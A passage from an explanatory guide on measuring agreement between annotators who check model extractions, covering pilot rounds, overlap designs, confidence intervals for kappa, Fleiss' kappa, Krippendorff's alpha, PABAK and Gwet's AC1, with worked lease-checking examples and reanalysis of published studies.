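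Sturm and colleagues then built their reference answers from the 176 abstracts on which the annotators agreed and dropped the other 23. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.87 against those answers. On all 199 abstracts, it scored 0.82 against the first annotator and 0.65 against the second. The dropped abstracts included many of the cases that better instructions would have needed to cover.

Annotators who check a list produced by a model may need both kappa and F1. They mark each entry on the list correct or wrong, so kappa works as usual. If they also add entries that the model missed, F1 is the better measure for these additions, because nobody can count the possible entries that both annotators rightly left out.

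### A pilot round

People who write instructions need to test them, because they cannot foresee every doubtful case. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which a junior doctor and a geriatrician read letters from Scottish hospitals and marked spans that mentioned any of 12 conditions common in old age, such as falls, delirium and malnutrition. They also recorded attributes, such as whether the condition was described as absent, only suspected or in the past.

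The two annotators first worked through the same 50 documents separately. They then met, settled every disagreement and added clarifications and examples to the guidelines. After that they separately annotated another 409 documents under the revised version. Agreement was higher on every measure:

| Measure | Pilot (50 documents) | After revision (409 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for spans, with attributes | 0.630 | 0.721 |
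| F1 for spans, condition only | 0.762 | 0.823 |
| Kappa for whole documents, with attributes | 0.709 | 0.789 |
| Kappa for whole documents, condition only | 0.851 | 0.924 |

On the most detailed task, the gap to perfect agreement shrank by about a quarter, from 0.370 to 0.279. Guellil and colleagues credit the revised guidelines and working in rounds. That is plausible, but the second set of documents may have been easier, and the annotators had more experience by then. The starting score is also imprecise because it comes from only fifty documents. Nobody annotated the later documents under the old guidelines, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new wording.

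Dropping the attributes from the labels raised F1 in the pilot from 0.630 to 0.762, more than either span score improved after the revision. Agreement was also higher for whole documents than for spans. After the revision, F1 for the condition alone was 0.934 for documents and 0.823 for spans, although the document labels came automatically from the same spans. In the lease example, a larger item lowered agreement because it combined four separate questions. But a hospital letter may mention the same fall three times, and an annotator who misses one mention still gives the document the right label. A project that only needs to know which patients have fallen can label whole documents and skip the exact wording.

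The guidelines are useful because they cover specific phrases that two sensible people could label differently. "She slipped but did not fall" counts as a mention of a fall, with the attribute for negation. A patient who starts taking supplements after seeing a dietitian counts as malnourished, even if the letter never uses the word. "Confused and agitated" counts as two mentions of delirium, because either word would be enough alone. The guidelines also distinguish "suspected", which means that the doctor who wrote the letter was unsure of the diagnosis, from "low confidence", which means that the annotator is unsure of the label.

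Sometimes disagreements are a reason to change the question itself. Yang and colleagues based their annotators' guidelines on the prompts for the models, adding detail and examples, but the annotators still disagreed about what counted as natural language generation. Most disagreements involved papers about sorting text into categories or generating something other than ordinary language. The team narrowed its definition to open-ended text in natural language and excluded 15 kinds of task from the analysis. The new definition was clearer, but the results cover less of the field.

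The same team used a three-point scale to check longer answers, such as lists of datasets and evaluation criteria. Annotators compared the models' answers for 60 papers with their own and scored each answer as a mismatch, a partial match or a full match. Average scores for the 11 fields ranged from 2.52 to 2.91 out of 3. An average of 2.52 could mean that about half the answers were partial matches and the rest full matches, or that about a quarter were mismatches and the rest full matches. A pilot should keep the count for each label, since these two cases need different remedies.

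A pilot for the lease check might use ten leases, including a few with unusual notice terms or missing pages. A and B would judge all 40 fields independently, then sort their disagreements by field and by pair of verdicts. Ten disagreements about notice periods probably mean that one rule is missing, while ten scattered across all the fields suggest haste or fatigue. Each new rule should come with one example that is barely correct and one that is barely incorrect. A and B should then measure agreement on leases they have not discussed, because their agreement on the old ones would partly reflect their memory of what they had settled.

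James lists under-specified instructions, insufficient training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes of low agreement. The discussion after a pilot helps to tell these apart. If A had never considered that a notice period might change after five years, a sentence in the instructions will fix the problem. If A and B know the rule but still read the same clause differently, the lease itself may be ambiguous, and the company will have to ask a lawyer or record the field as uncertain.

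## Sharing out items among pairs and triples of annotators

After the pilot, someone has to decide which annotators judge which items. Suppose the property company now has 600 extracted fields to check and three annotators, A, B and C. If only one annotator checks each field, the 600 verdicts take 20 hours at two minutes each, but their agreement can't be measured. If all three check every field, the 1,800 verdicts take 60 hours.

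### Five ways to divide 600 fields

Most projects choose something in between. Suppose the company pays for 840 verdicts, which take 28 hours. After one verdict on every field, 240 remain for the overlap. A second verdict on a field uses one of these, and having all three annotators judge it uses two, so the company can have 240 fields checked by two people or 120 checked by three.

| Design | Verdicts | Fields with more than one verdict | Fields shared by each pair |
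|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per field | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone checks everything | 1,800 | 600 | 600 |
| Fixed pair (A and B), C alone | 840 | 240 | 240 for A and B, none with C |
| Rotating pairs | 840 | 240 | 80 |
| Common core checked by all three | 840 | 120 | 120 |

With full overlap, all three annotators check every field, so when there are two possible labels, one always has a majority. This is worth the money when each final verdict matters, for example when the company will use the 600 fields as an answer key for testing other models, but it is expensive if the company only wants to measure agreement.

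Getting a final verdict on every field takes less work if A and B check all 600 and C checks only those on which they differ. If they differ on 15%, the three annotators give 1,290 verdicts in total. C's verdicts can't be used to measure agreement, though, because C sees only disputed fields.

The fixed pair gives the most precise figure for A and B but none for C. If the company allocated fields at random, it could still notice that C flags far more fields than A or B, but it could not tell which of C's flags they would have shared.

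With rotating pairs, A and B share 80 fields, A and C another 80, and B and C another 80. Every annotator is compared with both others, and twice as many fields are checked by more than one annotator as in the common core. But each pair judges different fields, so A and C may agree less than A and B only because the fields A and C shared were harder.

The common core removes that doubt, because all three pairs judge the same 120 fields. It also produces 360 comparisons instead of 240. These contain less information than 360 independent comparisons, because three people choosing between two labels cannot all differ. Either all three pairs agree on a field or exactly one pair does.

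The company can also mix the two. With a core of 60 fields and another 120 for rotating pairs, the total is again 840 verdicts, and each pair shares 100 fields.

*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* describes a similar plan for two observers. Each scored communication in two thirds of every animal's trials, so they shared a third of each animal's trials. For the shared trials, the researchers picked one observer's scores at random for the final data. This plan avoided relying on a single observer's judgement for any animal, without requiring either observer to watch every trial.

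### Hidden repeats

None of these designs measures how consistently an annotator judges the same field. To measure this, the company can put some fields back into the same annotator's queue later, without telling the annotator. Forty repeats for each of the three annotators would add 120 verdicts.

Repeats help to separate slips from differences in interpretation. Suppose A and B each give the wrong label by accident on 5% of fields. Each would then match their own earlier verdict on 90.5% of repeats, and if they followed the same rules, they would also match each other on 90.5% of shared fields. Slips would account for 9.5 points of the 15-point disagreement in the lease example, and the other 5.5 points would have another cause, such as different readings of the instructions. If each instead matched their own earlier verdict on 99% of repeats, nearly all the disagreement would come from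 such differences.

Forty repeats are too few to judge one annotator's consistency firmly. At 90% self-agreement, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points, though pooling the three annotators lowers it to under 3. Annotators can also look more consistent than they are because they remember their earlier answers. In *From Guidelines to Social Media*, a study of YouTube videos about trauma-informed care, the researchers recoded ten randomly chosen videos within two weeks and reported a kappa of 0.94 with their own earlier coding. They drew the sample themselves, so they knew which videos were repeats. A longer gap and unannounced repeats would have made the test stricter.

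### Drawing the shared items and hiding them

The shared items can represent the other items only if the two sets are similar, so a random number generator should choose the shared items before work starts. The first 120 fields would be a poor choice because annotators are still learning when they check them. Choosing fields that somebody found difficult would make agreement look worse than it is.

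A simple random draw can miss a small group of documents. If 480 of the 600 fields come from typed leases and 120 from old scans, the company can draw 96 core fields at random from the typed leases and 24 from the scans. If it draws more scanned fields to measure agreement on them separately, it has to weight the two groups by their true shares when it calculates an overall figure. Samples that deliberately contain extra suspected errors need the same weighting.

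*How Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder, Developmental Language Disorder, and Typical Language* describes how researchers checked their coding of children's definitions of words. They used a random number generator to pick nine children, a quarter of the total, with three from each diagnostic group. They left out everything they had used for training, hid each child's diagnosis from the second coder and calculated kappa before anyone discussed the disagreements.

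They justified the 25% by citing advice to double-code between 20% and 30% of the data. Such rules are convenient, but the precision of kappa depends mainly on the number of shared items and hardly at all on the percentage. Double-coding 20% of the data gives a useful 120 shared items when there are 600 fields, but only 20 when there are 100, which is nearly useless.

The shared items should also be spread over the whole checking period. Annotators get faster, tire and gradually settle on their own ways of handling doubtful cases, so items shared only in the first week don't show how well they agree later. If the check lasts six weeks, each annotator could receive 20 core fields a week, mixed with about 27 fields of their own.

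Annotators may take more care over a field if they know a colleague will also check it, and the measured agreement would then be too high to represent the fields they check alone. Shared fields should therefore look like all the others and appear in a different order in each annotator's queue. The project can tell annotators that some fields are shared, but not which ones. Annotators should take questions about particular fields to whoever runs the check, because if A asks B about a difficult clause and both then enter the same verdict, the project counts one opinion twice.

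### How many shared items are enough

A kappa from a sample would have come out differently with other items. The approximate standard error, which measures the size of this variation, is

standard error = √[ Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²) ]

where n is the number of shared items. In the 200-field lease example, Po is 0.85 and Pe is 0.71, so the standard error is 0.087. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a kappa of 0.48, it runs from 0.31 to 0.65.

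The table shows the interval for one pair with the same agreement but different numbers of shared fields.

| Shared fields | 95% interval around 0.48 | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.82 | a small pilot |
| 80 | 0.21 to 0.75 | rotating pairs |
| 120 | 0.26 to 0.70 | common core |
| 200 | 0.31 to 0.65 | the original lease check |
| 240 | 0.33 to 0.64 | fixed pair |
| 600 | 0.38 to 0.58 | full overlap |

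With 50 shared fields, the interval extends from "slight" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, so the result gives very little information about agreement. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

The same arithmetic can compare rotating pairs with a common core. If the company needs only one average for the whole team, the two designs are nearly equally precise, with a margin of about ±0.16 for rotating pairs and ±0.17 for the core. The core is much better for comparing pairs. When all pairs really agree equally well, two kappas will often differ by chance by up to about 0.38 with rotating pairs, but only by up to about 0.24 with the core. For three annotators, the core seems the better default, unless getting a second look at more fields matters more than finding out who disagrees with whom.

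Rotation works badly when there are many annotators and few items. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, nine people, mostly psychiatrists, worked in eight pairs to diagnose personality disorders in 67 subjects. The number of subjects each pair shared ranged from two to 19. The researchers analysed only the four pairs with the most subjects and left out the other 14 subjects. Even 19 shared items would be too few for the lease example, where the formula would give an interval from −0.07 to 1.04.

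Kappa cannot exceed 1, so an upper limit above 1 shows that the formula is approximate. It treats Pe as known exactly. The longer formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 allows for uncertainty in the label frequencies. It gives 0.33 to 0.64 for the 200 fields, so the short formula is good enough for planning here.

The short formula is useless when agreement is perfect, because it gives a standard error of zero. In all 18 trials of one phase of the chimpanzee study, an additional observer who didn't know the study's predictions agreed with the original scores on whether the animals succeeded, so kappa was 1. That is a good result, but it doesn't prove that agreement is perfect, because two people who agree on 85% of items in the long run would agree on 18 in a row about one time in 19.

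To plan an overlap, one can solve the formula for n:

n = Po(1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)² × (1.96 / w)²

where w is the margin on either side of kappa. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* used this calculation for a test of an AI tool that classifies dental scans. For overbite, which had three categories, the researchers expected a kappa of 0.35 and a Pe of 0.348. They needed about 56 patients for a margin of 0.20, and they had 59.

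The lease check needs 146 fields for the same margin, mainly because its expected agreement is so high. Dividing by (1 − Pe)² magnifies the uncertainty in Po, and 1 − Pe is 0.29 for the leases but 0.65 for overbite.

*Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review for medical researchers, gives an example that requires 784 observations when the expected kappa is 0.70, half the outcomes are positive and the desired precision is 0.05. Those assumptions imply the same 85% agreement as in the lease check, but the lease check would need about 2,330 fields for equal precision because most of its verdicts are "correct". The review describes 0.05 as the width of the interval, but 784 observations give a margin of 0.05 on each side. A total width of 0.05 would require four times as many observations.

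A sample large enough to estimate kappa can still contain almost no examples of a rare label. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score* describes a study in which three people assessed wounds after caesarean sections. The researchers expected a kappa of 0.5 and wanted an interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Their software calculated that they needed 102 women. They also expected severe infections in 1% of cases, so a sample of that size would include about one. That is too few to show whether the three would agree about severe infections, whatever the overall kappa.

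### Several fields from one document

The formula assumes that each shared item provides separate information, but fields from the same lease often don't, because a bad scan or a badly drafted contract can cause disagreement on several of them at once. The 200 fields in the lease example came from only 50 leases.

In the extreme case, A and B would either agree on all four fields of a lease or disagree on all four. The 200 fields would then carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the correct interval would be 0.14 to 0.82 instead of 0.31 to 0.65. Real data usually fall between this case and full independence. A common correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per document and r is the correlation between disagreements in the same document. If r is 0.2, the 200 fields carry as much information as 125 independent ones, and the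 interval is 0.27 to 0.70.

Two hundred fields from 200 different leases would therefore give a more precise kappa, but they would take longer because the annotators would have to read four times as many leases. If annotators spend most of their time finding the right clause, spreading the fields out adds little time. If they spend most of it reading the lease, it may be better to share whole leases and accept the wider interval.

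Bootstrapping can take account of this grouping without an estimate of r. A computer draws 50 leases at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and calculates kappa from all the fields in the drawn leases. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The computer has to draw whole leases because drawing single fields would again treat them as unrelated.

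*Auto-Features*, the collection of car adverts, had two language models judge 1,445 links between phrases and car features from 471 adverts. GPT-6 Astra accepted 97.7% of the links, and resampling whole adverts gave an interval from 96.8% to 98.6%. Treating every link as independent would have given 96.9% to 98.5%. The difference is small because each advert had only about three links, but it grows when each document supplies dozens of items.

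### Agreement among three annotators

With three annotators, the simplest approach is to calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair and average the results. Reports should also give the separate values, since an average of 0.60 could come from three similar values or from one high value and two low ones.

Fleiss' kappa gives one figure for the whole group. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. Suppose A, B and C judged a core of 120 fields as follows:

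| Annotators who flagged the field | Fields | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84 | 3 of 3 |
| one | 18 | 1 of 3 |
| two | 9 | 1 of 3 |
| all three | 9 | 3 of 3 |

All pairs agree on 93 fields, and one pair in three agrees on the other 27. The average agreement, Po, is therefore (93 + 9) / 120 = 0.85. The annotators gave 63 flags among 360 verdicts, or 17.5%. Fleiss' kappa uses these pooled frequencies for every annotator, so Pe is 0.825² + 0.175² = 0.711. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.48.

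Suppose A gave 24 of the flags, B 18 and C 21, and that A and B disagreed on 18 fields, A and C on 19, and B and C on 17. All three pairwise values of Cohen's kappa are then also 0.48. The two methods give nearly the same result because the annotators flagged similar numbers of fields.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, which also pools the label frequencies, rather than Cohen's kappa. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) point this out in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* and call the statistic Fleiss' K to avoid confusion.

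Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the verdicts and dealt them out again at random. Any item with at least two verdicts counts, no matter who gave them. Items with one verdict drop out because there is nothing to compare.

For two annotators and labels without an order, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi. The exact relation is alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / N, where N is the total number of verdicts, so the difference is tiny with 400 verdicts. James wrongly states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this situation. The mistake makes no difference in the lease example, where all three coefficients are 0.48. But suppose A flags 20 of 200 fields and B flags the same 20 and another 60. Cohen's kappa is then 0.29,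 while pi and alpha are both 0.20, because Cohen's kappa partly discounts the fact that B is stricter than A. A project that reports alpha in one round and Cohen's kappa in the next could mistake this difference for an improvement.

The choice between Fleiss' kappa and alpha depends mostly on whether the verdicts are complete. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of verdicts on every item, so it works for a common core and for rotating pairs, where each shared field has two verdicts, but not for a mixture of the two. If C falls ill and misses 20 of the 120 core fields, Fleiss' kappa can use only the other 100. Alpha can also use A's and B's verdicts on the 20 fields C missed.

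Zapf and colleagues tested both measures in simulations with 50, 100 or 200 items. With complete data, the two measures gave practically identical results. They then deleted verdicts at random in three of the scenarios, each with 100 items. When half the verdicts were missing, Fleiss' kappa was between 24% and 26% too low on average, while alpha stayed within 1% of the true value. Fleiss' kappa was too low because, with five annotators and half the verdicts gone, only about three items in 100 still have all five verdicts.

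The deletions were random, like the gaps in a planned overlap. If annotators can skip difficult fields, the gaps are no longer random, and alpha will measure agreement on the easier fields.

The simulations also favoured bootstrap intervals made by resampling whole items, with all the verdicts on each. For both measures, these intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time, especially with 200 items. The standard formula for Fleiss' kappa usually gave intervals that contained it less often than they should have, and a bootstrap method that Krippendorff had proposed for alpha managed only about 60% in the simulations with 100 items. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* likewise recommends bootstrapping for Fleiss' kappa, and using alpha when data are missing. Anyone who uses statistical software for alpha should check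 which bootstrap method it applies.

### Three published designs

*From annotation to adaptation* (Andrew, Potier and colleagues, 2026) describes 490 French hospital reports in which two annotators marked expressions of time and linked them to symptoms and diseases. To measure agreement, both annotators independently annotated the same 50 reports. Software had already marked the symptoms and diseases, so the agreement figures don't cover that step. In the main phase, the annotators settled disagreements by discussion and took unresolved cases to a third person.

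Fifty shared reports are enough for common labels. The full collection has about 25 links per report, so the shared reports should contain around 1,270 links. The most common type marks a condition that began before a given time and continued into it. It should appear about 660 times, and agreement on it, measured by F1, was 0.94. The link for a condition ending at a given time has an F1 of 0.90, but should appear only about 22 times. If each annotator marked 22 such links, a single mismatch would lower F1 by 4.5 points. These links are also clustered, because they all come from the same 50 reports.

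The shared items still revealed a clear difference between the annotators. For links that mark a partial overlap in time, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.60, so one annotator used the label about one and a half times as often as the other. Andrew and colleagues attribute the low agreement on this label to subtle distinctions between types of link. A rule for choosing between the types would probably help more than increasing the number of shared items.

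The 50 reports may not represent ordinary work. The annotators completed them under a separate procedure, so they may have known that someone would compare their answers and taken more care than usual. In ordinary reports, they could also discuss difficult cases, so the final labels there could be better or worse than the agreement figures suggest.

In *Auto-Features*, the work of a large team overlapped by accident, which gave little information about agreement. The annotators produced 5,440 records linking a phrase to car features, but only 108 of the tasks were completed by more than one person. These gave 118 comparisons among 40 annotators, and each annotator took part in about six on average. Forty people can form 780 pairs, so most pairs had no tasks in common.

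That was enough for a rough estimate of the group's kappa, 0.641, with a 95% interval from 0.549 to 0.725. The annotators could discuss uncertain cases, so some of their agreement may not have been independent. This kappa treats each of about 16 options per task as a separate yes-or-no decision. A version of alpha that compares whole sets of options gave a lower figure, 0.556, for the same people and tasks.

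The annotators shared far too few items for the team to judge individuals. The team had planned to exclude anyone who agreed poorly both with a language model and with other annotators, but there were so few comparisons between annotators that this rule flagged nobody. The team then removed two of the 44 annotator identities because of their disagreement with the model alone. One had a kappa of 0.03 on 6 records and the other 0.23 on 24. A manual review confirmed that both had misunderstood the task. One of them, for instance, had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

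Giving all 44 annotators the same ten tasks would have let the team compare each annotator with the 43 others. This would have taken 440 records, or 8% of the total. Ten tasks are too few for a precise kappa, but probably enough to identify an annotator who habitually links unrelated features.

The small overlap also weakened the comparison between people and the model. The model's kappa with the human annotators was 0.682, slightly above the 0.641 between humans. But the first figure comes from 1,301 records and the second from the 108 shared tasks, which may have been easier or harder. The team therefore claimed only that the model was as reliable as an additional human annotator.

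*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes using language models to label billions of web pages by subject, type and quality. To find out whether people would give similar labels, the company had six annotators label 1,150 documents in four categories. A, B and C each labelled one half, and D, E and F each labelled the other, so members of different teams shared no documents and couldn't be compared directly. The kappas, averaged over the four categories, were 0.41, 0.50 and 0.54 in one team and 0.38, 0.42 and 0.51 in the other.

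Each pair within a team shared 575 documents, which is a large overlap, but the two teams labelled no documents in common. The design therefore can't show whether the second team's lower average (0.44, against 0.48 for the first) came from less consistent labelling or harder documents. It also can't show whether the teams read the instructions differently. A, B and C could have settled on one meaning of "advanced reasoning" and D, E and F on another without lowering agreement within either team.

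Only two language models labelled both halves. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had an average kappa of 0.65 with the first team and 0.60 with the second, and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.68 and 0.63. The second half may have been harder, or its annotators may have applied the categories less like the models did. Separate figures for the two models' agreement with each other on each half would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the company published only one figure, 0.81.

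The same amount of work could have given every pair of annotators documents in common. Six people can form 20 teams of three, and a suitable choice of ten teams includes every pair exactly twice. If each of the ten teams had been given 115 documents, each annotator would still have labelled 575 documents and each document would still have had three sets of labels. Each of the 15 pairs would have shared 230 documents, instead of six pairs sharing 575 and nine sharing none.

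## When nearly every extraction is correct: high agreement and a kappa near zero

Good extraction models make few errors. In M4FC, for example, the team's own check found errors in only 0.7% of the labels. Two people who check such output will agree about almost everything, yet their kappa may be close to zero. Researchers have argued since 1990 over whether such a low kappa reflects a problem with the annotators or with the statistic.

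### Why kappa falls as errors become rare

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the problem in 1990 in a pair of articles titled "High agreement but low kappa". *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with invented pairs of annotators who agree on 85 of 100 items. In one pair, both annotators use the two labels about equally often, so chance would produce 50 disagreements. They disagree on 15 items, which is 30% of 50, so kappa is 0.70. In another pair, both annotators give one label to most items, so chance would produce only 22 disagreements. Their 15 disagreements are 68% of 22, so kappa is 0.32.

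Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can be higher when two annotators use the labels at different rates, because the formula counts part of the resulting disagreement as chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with 60% agreement. Kappa is 0.13 when one annotator says "yes" to 60% of the items and the other to 70%, and 0.26 when the rates are 60% and 30%.

To see the effect of rare errors, suppose that two annotators each catch 80% of wrong entries and mistakenly flag 2% of right ones, however rare wrong entries are, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

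| Entries that are wrong | Percent agreement | Kappa | Share of one annotator's flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 98% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.67 | 91% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.52 | 68% |
| 2% | 96% | 0.35 | 45% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 | 29% |

As the model improves from 20% errors to 1%, percent agreement rises and kappa falls by two thirds, although the annotators work exactly as well as before. The lower kappa reflects a change in their flags, most of which now fall on correct entries. In 1,000 entries, ten of which are wrong, each annotator flags eight of the wrong entries and about 20 correct ones. The two annotators flag many of the same errors, but their false flags mostly fall on different entries. If the company changed every entry that one of them flagged, most of the changes would be mistakes.

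According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox starts when one result accounts for more than 60% of cases, if annotators recognise both results equally well. That threshold is too strict to be useful. For two annotators who are right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect entries, kappa is 0.81 when half the entries are correct and 0.80 when 60% are. In the table above, kappa is higher with 80% of entries correct than with 50%. Kappa declines gradually, and the decline becomes serious only when errors are rare compared with the annotators' false flags.

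### Three experts and a kappa of 0.067

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how AI agents reason during scientific tasks. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled steps in the agents' traces (step-by-step records of their work) as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on (the nodes). It also marked the connections between them (the edges), such as which hypothesis a test addressed. Three experts then independently checked the model's labels in 25 of the 626 traces.

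The experts agreed on 92.6% of items, but their kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore also reported the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which was 0.853. One passage in the paper gives PABAK as 92.6%, but that is the percent agreement. The kappa and PABAK are averages of six comparisons, since three pairs of experts each checked both nodes and edges.

The paper has no two-by-two tables, but its percentages are enough to reconstruct one for two of the experts, R1 and R2. R1 accepted 92.8% of 543 nodes and so flagged 39. R2 accepted 99.3% of 542 nodes and so flagged 4. They agreed on 92.1% of the 542 nodes they both checked, so they disagreed on 43. No other whole-number counts give these percentages after rounding. Since 39 and 4 add up to 43, R1 and R2 never flagged the same node.

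| Reconstruction | R2: correct | R2: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1: correct** | 499 | 4 | 503 |
| **R1: wrong** | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| **Total** | 538 | 4 | 542 |

Observed agreement is 0.9207 and chance agreement is 0.9217, so kappa is −0.014. PABAK is 0.841. Both coefficients match the published values, which supports the reconstruction.

The same method works for the other comparisons, with the published kappas as an additional constraint:

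| Items and pair | Number of items | Flags by each expert | Flags in common | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, R1 and R2 | 542 | 39 and 4 | 0 | 92.1% | −0.014 | 0.841 |
| Nodes, R1 and R3 | 416 | 26 and 3 | 3 | 94.5% | 0.197 | 0.889 |
| Nodes, R2 and R3 | 415 | 2 and 3 | 0 | 98.8% | −0.006 | 0.976 |
| Edges, R1 and R2 | 433 | 56 and 1 | 0 | 86.8% | −0.005 | 0.737 |
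| Edges, R1 and R3 | 343 | 43 and 14 | 8 | 88.0% | 0.233 | 0.761 |
| Edges, R2 and R3 | 343 | 1 and 14 | 0 | 95.6% | −0.005 | 0.913 |

### Rare disagreements or no agreement about errors

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the large share of "correct" verdicts deflates kappa, and that PABAK confirms that disagreements are rare. There is a good case for this reading. R1 and R2 disagreed on only 43 of 542 nodes. Kappa treats nearly all of their 499 joint approvals as agreement expected by chance, although two experts who read a label and find it correct have a better reason than chance to agree. Kappa also had little room to rise, because R2 flagged only four nodes. Even if R1 had flagged all four, kappa would have been only 0.175.

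But R1 and R2 did not agree on which labels were wrong. R2 accepted all 39 nodes that R1 flagged, and R1 accepted all four that R2 flagged. If their flags were unrelated, they would have had 0.3 nodes in common on average, and none about 74% of the time. The negative kappa therefore means that their flags overlapped no more than unrelated flags would, and it is not evidence that the two worked from opposed rules.

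Their verdicts also leave the model's error rate uncertain. R1's verdicts put it at 7.2% of nodes and 12.9% of edges, and R2's at 0.7% and 0.2%. These differences matter because the study looks for patterns made of several nodes and edges. If errors were independent, a pattern of three nodes and two edges would be entirely correct 61% of the time by R1's verdicts and 98% by R2's. Errors probably cluster, and some would not change the pattern, but the labels may not be good enough for this use even though disagreements are rare.

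The other pairs strengthen the case against PABAK. R1 flagged all three nodes that R3 flagged, and 8 of the 14 edges that R3 flagged, when fewer than two would be expected by chance. These two experts evidently recognised some of the same errors. Yet their PABAK is lower than R2 and R3's on both nodes and edges, although R2 and R3 had no flags in common. PABAK is highest for R2 and R3 because they flagged so few items.

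Ríos-García and colleagues also report that the experts agreed with the model on 95.7% of items, more than they agreed with each other, and take this as evidence of the model's quality. But when people verify a model's labels, agreeing with the model means not flagging its label as wrong. R1 disagreed with the model on 39 nodes and R2 on 4, an average of 21.5, while they disagreed with each other on 43. Average agreement with the model will exceed agreement between the two experts whenever their specific agreement on "wrong" is below 50%, however good or bad the model's labels are.

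### PABAK

For two labels, the formula is

PABAK = 2Po − 1

This is the same as the coefficient S, which sets Pe at 0.5 and was 0.70 for the lease check. It can be calculated from a two-by-two table by replacing the two agreement counts with their average, doing the same for the two disagreement counts, and then computing kappa as usual. For R1 and R2, the adjusted table has 249.5 shared flags instead of none.

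Ted Byrt and colleagues proposed PABAK in 1993 to separate the amount of disagreement from the effects of label frequencies. According to Shankar and Bangdiwala, Byrt's group recommended reporting two indices alongside kappa. The prevalence index is the difference between the two agreement counts, divided by the number of items, and the bias index is the same calculation for the two disagreement counts. For R1 and R2, the prevalence index is 499/542, or 0.92, and the bias index is 35/542, or 0.06. The indices show that nearly all the agreement is on one label and that one annotator flags more items than the other.

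PABAK only rescales percent agreement, so it doesn't correct for the agreement that annotators reach by mostly saying "correct". It also still changes with prevalence when the annotators' skill stays constant. For the two invented annotators who catch 80% of errors, PABAK rises from 0.81 when 20% of entries are wrong to 0.92 when 1% are, while kappa falls.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1 has the same structure as kappa but a different term for chance:

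AC1 = (Po − Pg) / (1 − Pg), where Pg = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of items each annotator flagged, averaged over the two. For R1 and R2, q is 43/1,084, or 0.040, so Pg is 0.076 and AC1 is 0.91.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain where Pg comes from. Gwet assumes that annotators are certain about some items and flip a fair coin on the rest. When at least one annotator flips a coin, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often at least one of them does so, so Gwet estimates it from the labels as 4q(1 − q), reasoning that an even split between labels may be a sign of guessing. Pg is half of that, 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.5.

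This gives a plausible argument for AC1. If nearly every extraction is plainly right, annotators seldom need to guess, and it seems unfair to put chance agreement above 90%, as kappa does. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports his objection that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. In that study, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, with kappas from 0.565 to 1 and AC1 values from 0.757 to 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 for unbalanced labels, and James rates AC1's sensitivity to imbalance as low and kappa's as high.

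Vach and Gerke object that Gwet's correction, 2q(1 − q), is the probability that two unrelated annotators with the same label frequencies will disagree, so AC1 subtracts expected disagreement from observed agreement. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises but the correction gets smaller. In their example, two annotators each say "yes" to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those frequencies. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

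The same thing can happen in an extraction check. If two people each flagged a random 2% of entries without opening any leases, they would agree on 96%. Their AC1 would be 0.96 and their PABAK 0.92, while their kappa would be zero. A high AC1 or PABAK therefore can't serve as evidence that annotators did their work.

Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value derived from the coin-flipping model, which naturally favours AC1. They leave open whether AC1 has some separate use, but both they and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* reject applying Landis and Koch's bands to it. A kappa of 0.91 is "almost perfect" under those bands, but the label does not carry over to an AC1 of 0.91.

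Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, B, which Bangdiwala devised. B is the sum of the squared agreement counts divided by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. For R1 and R2 it is 0.92, almost the same as percent agreement, so B doesn't show the lack of shared flags either.

To see what each statistic responds to, compare R1 and R2 with an invented pair who have the same 43 disagreements but flag 40 nodes in common:

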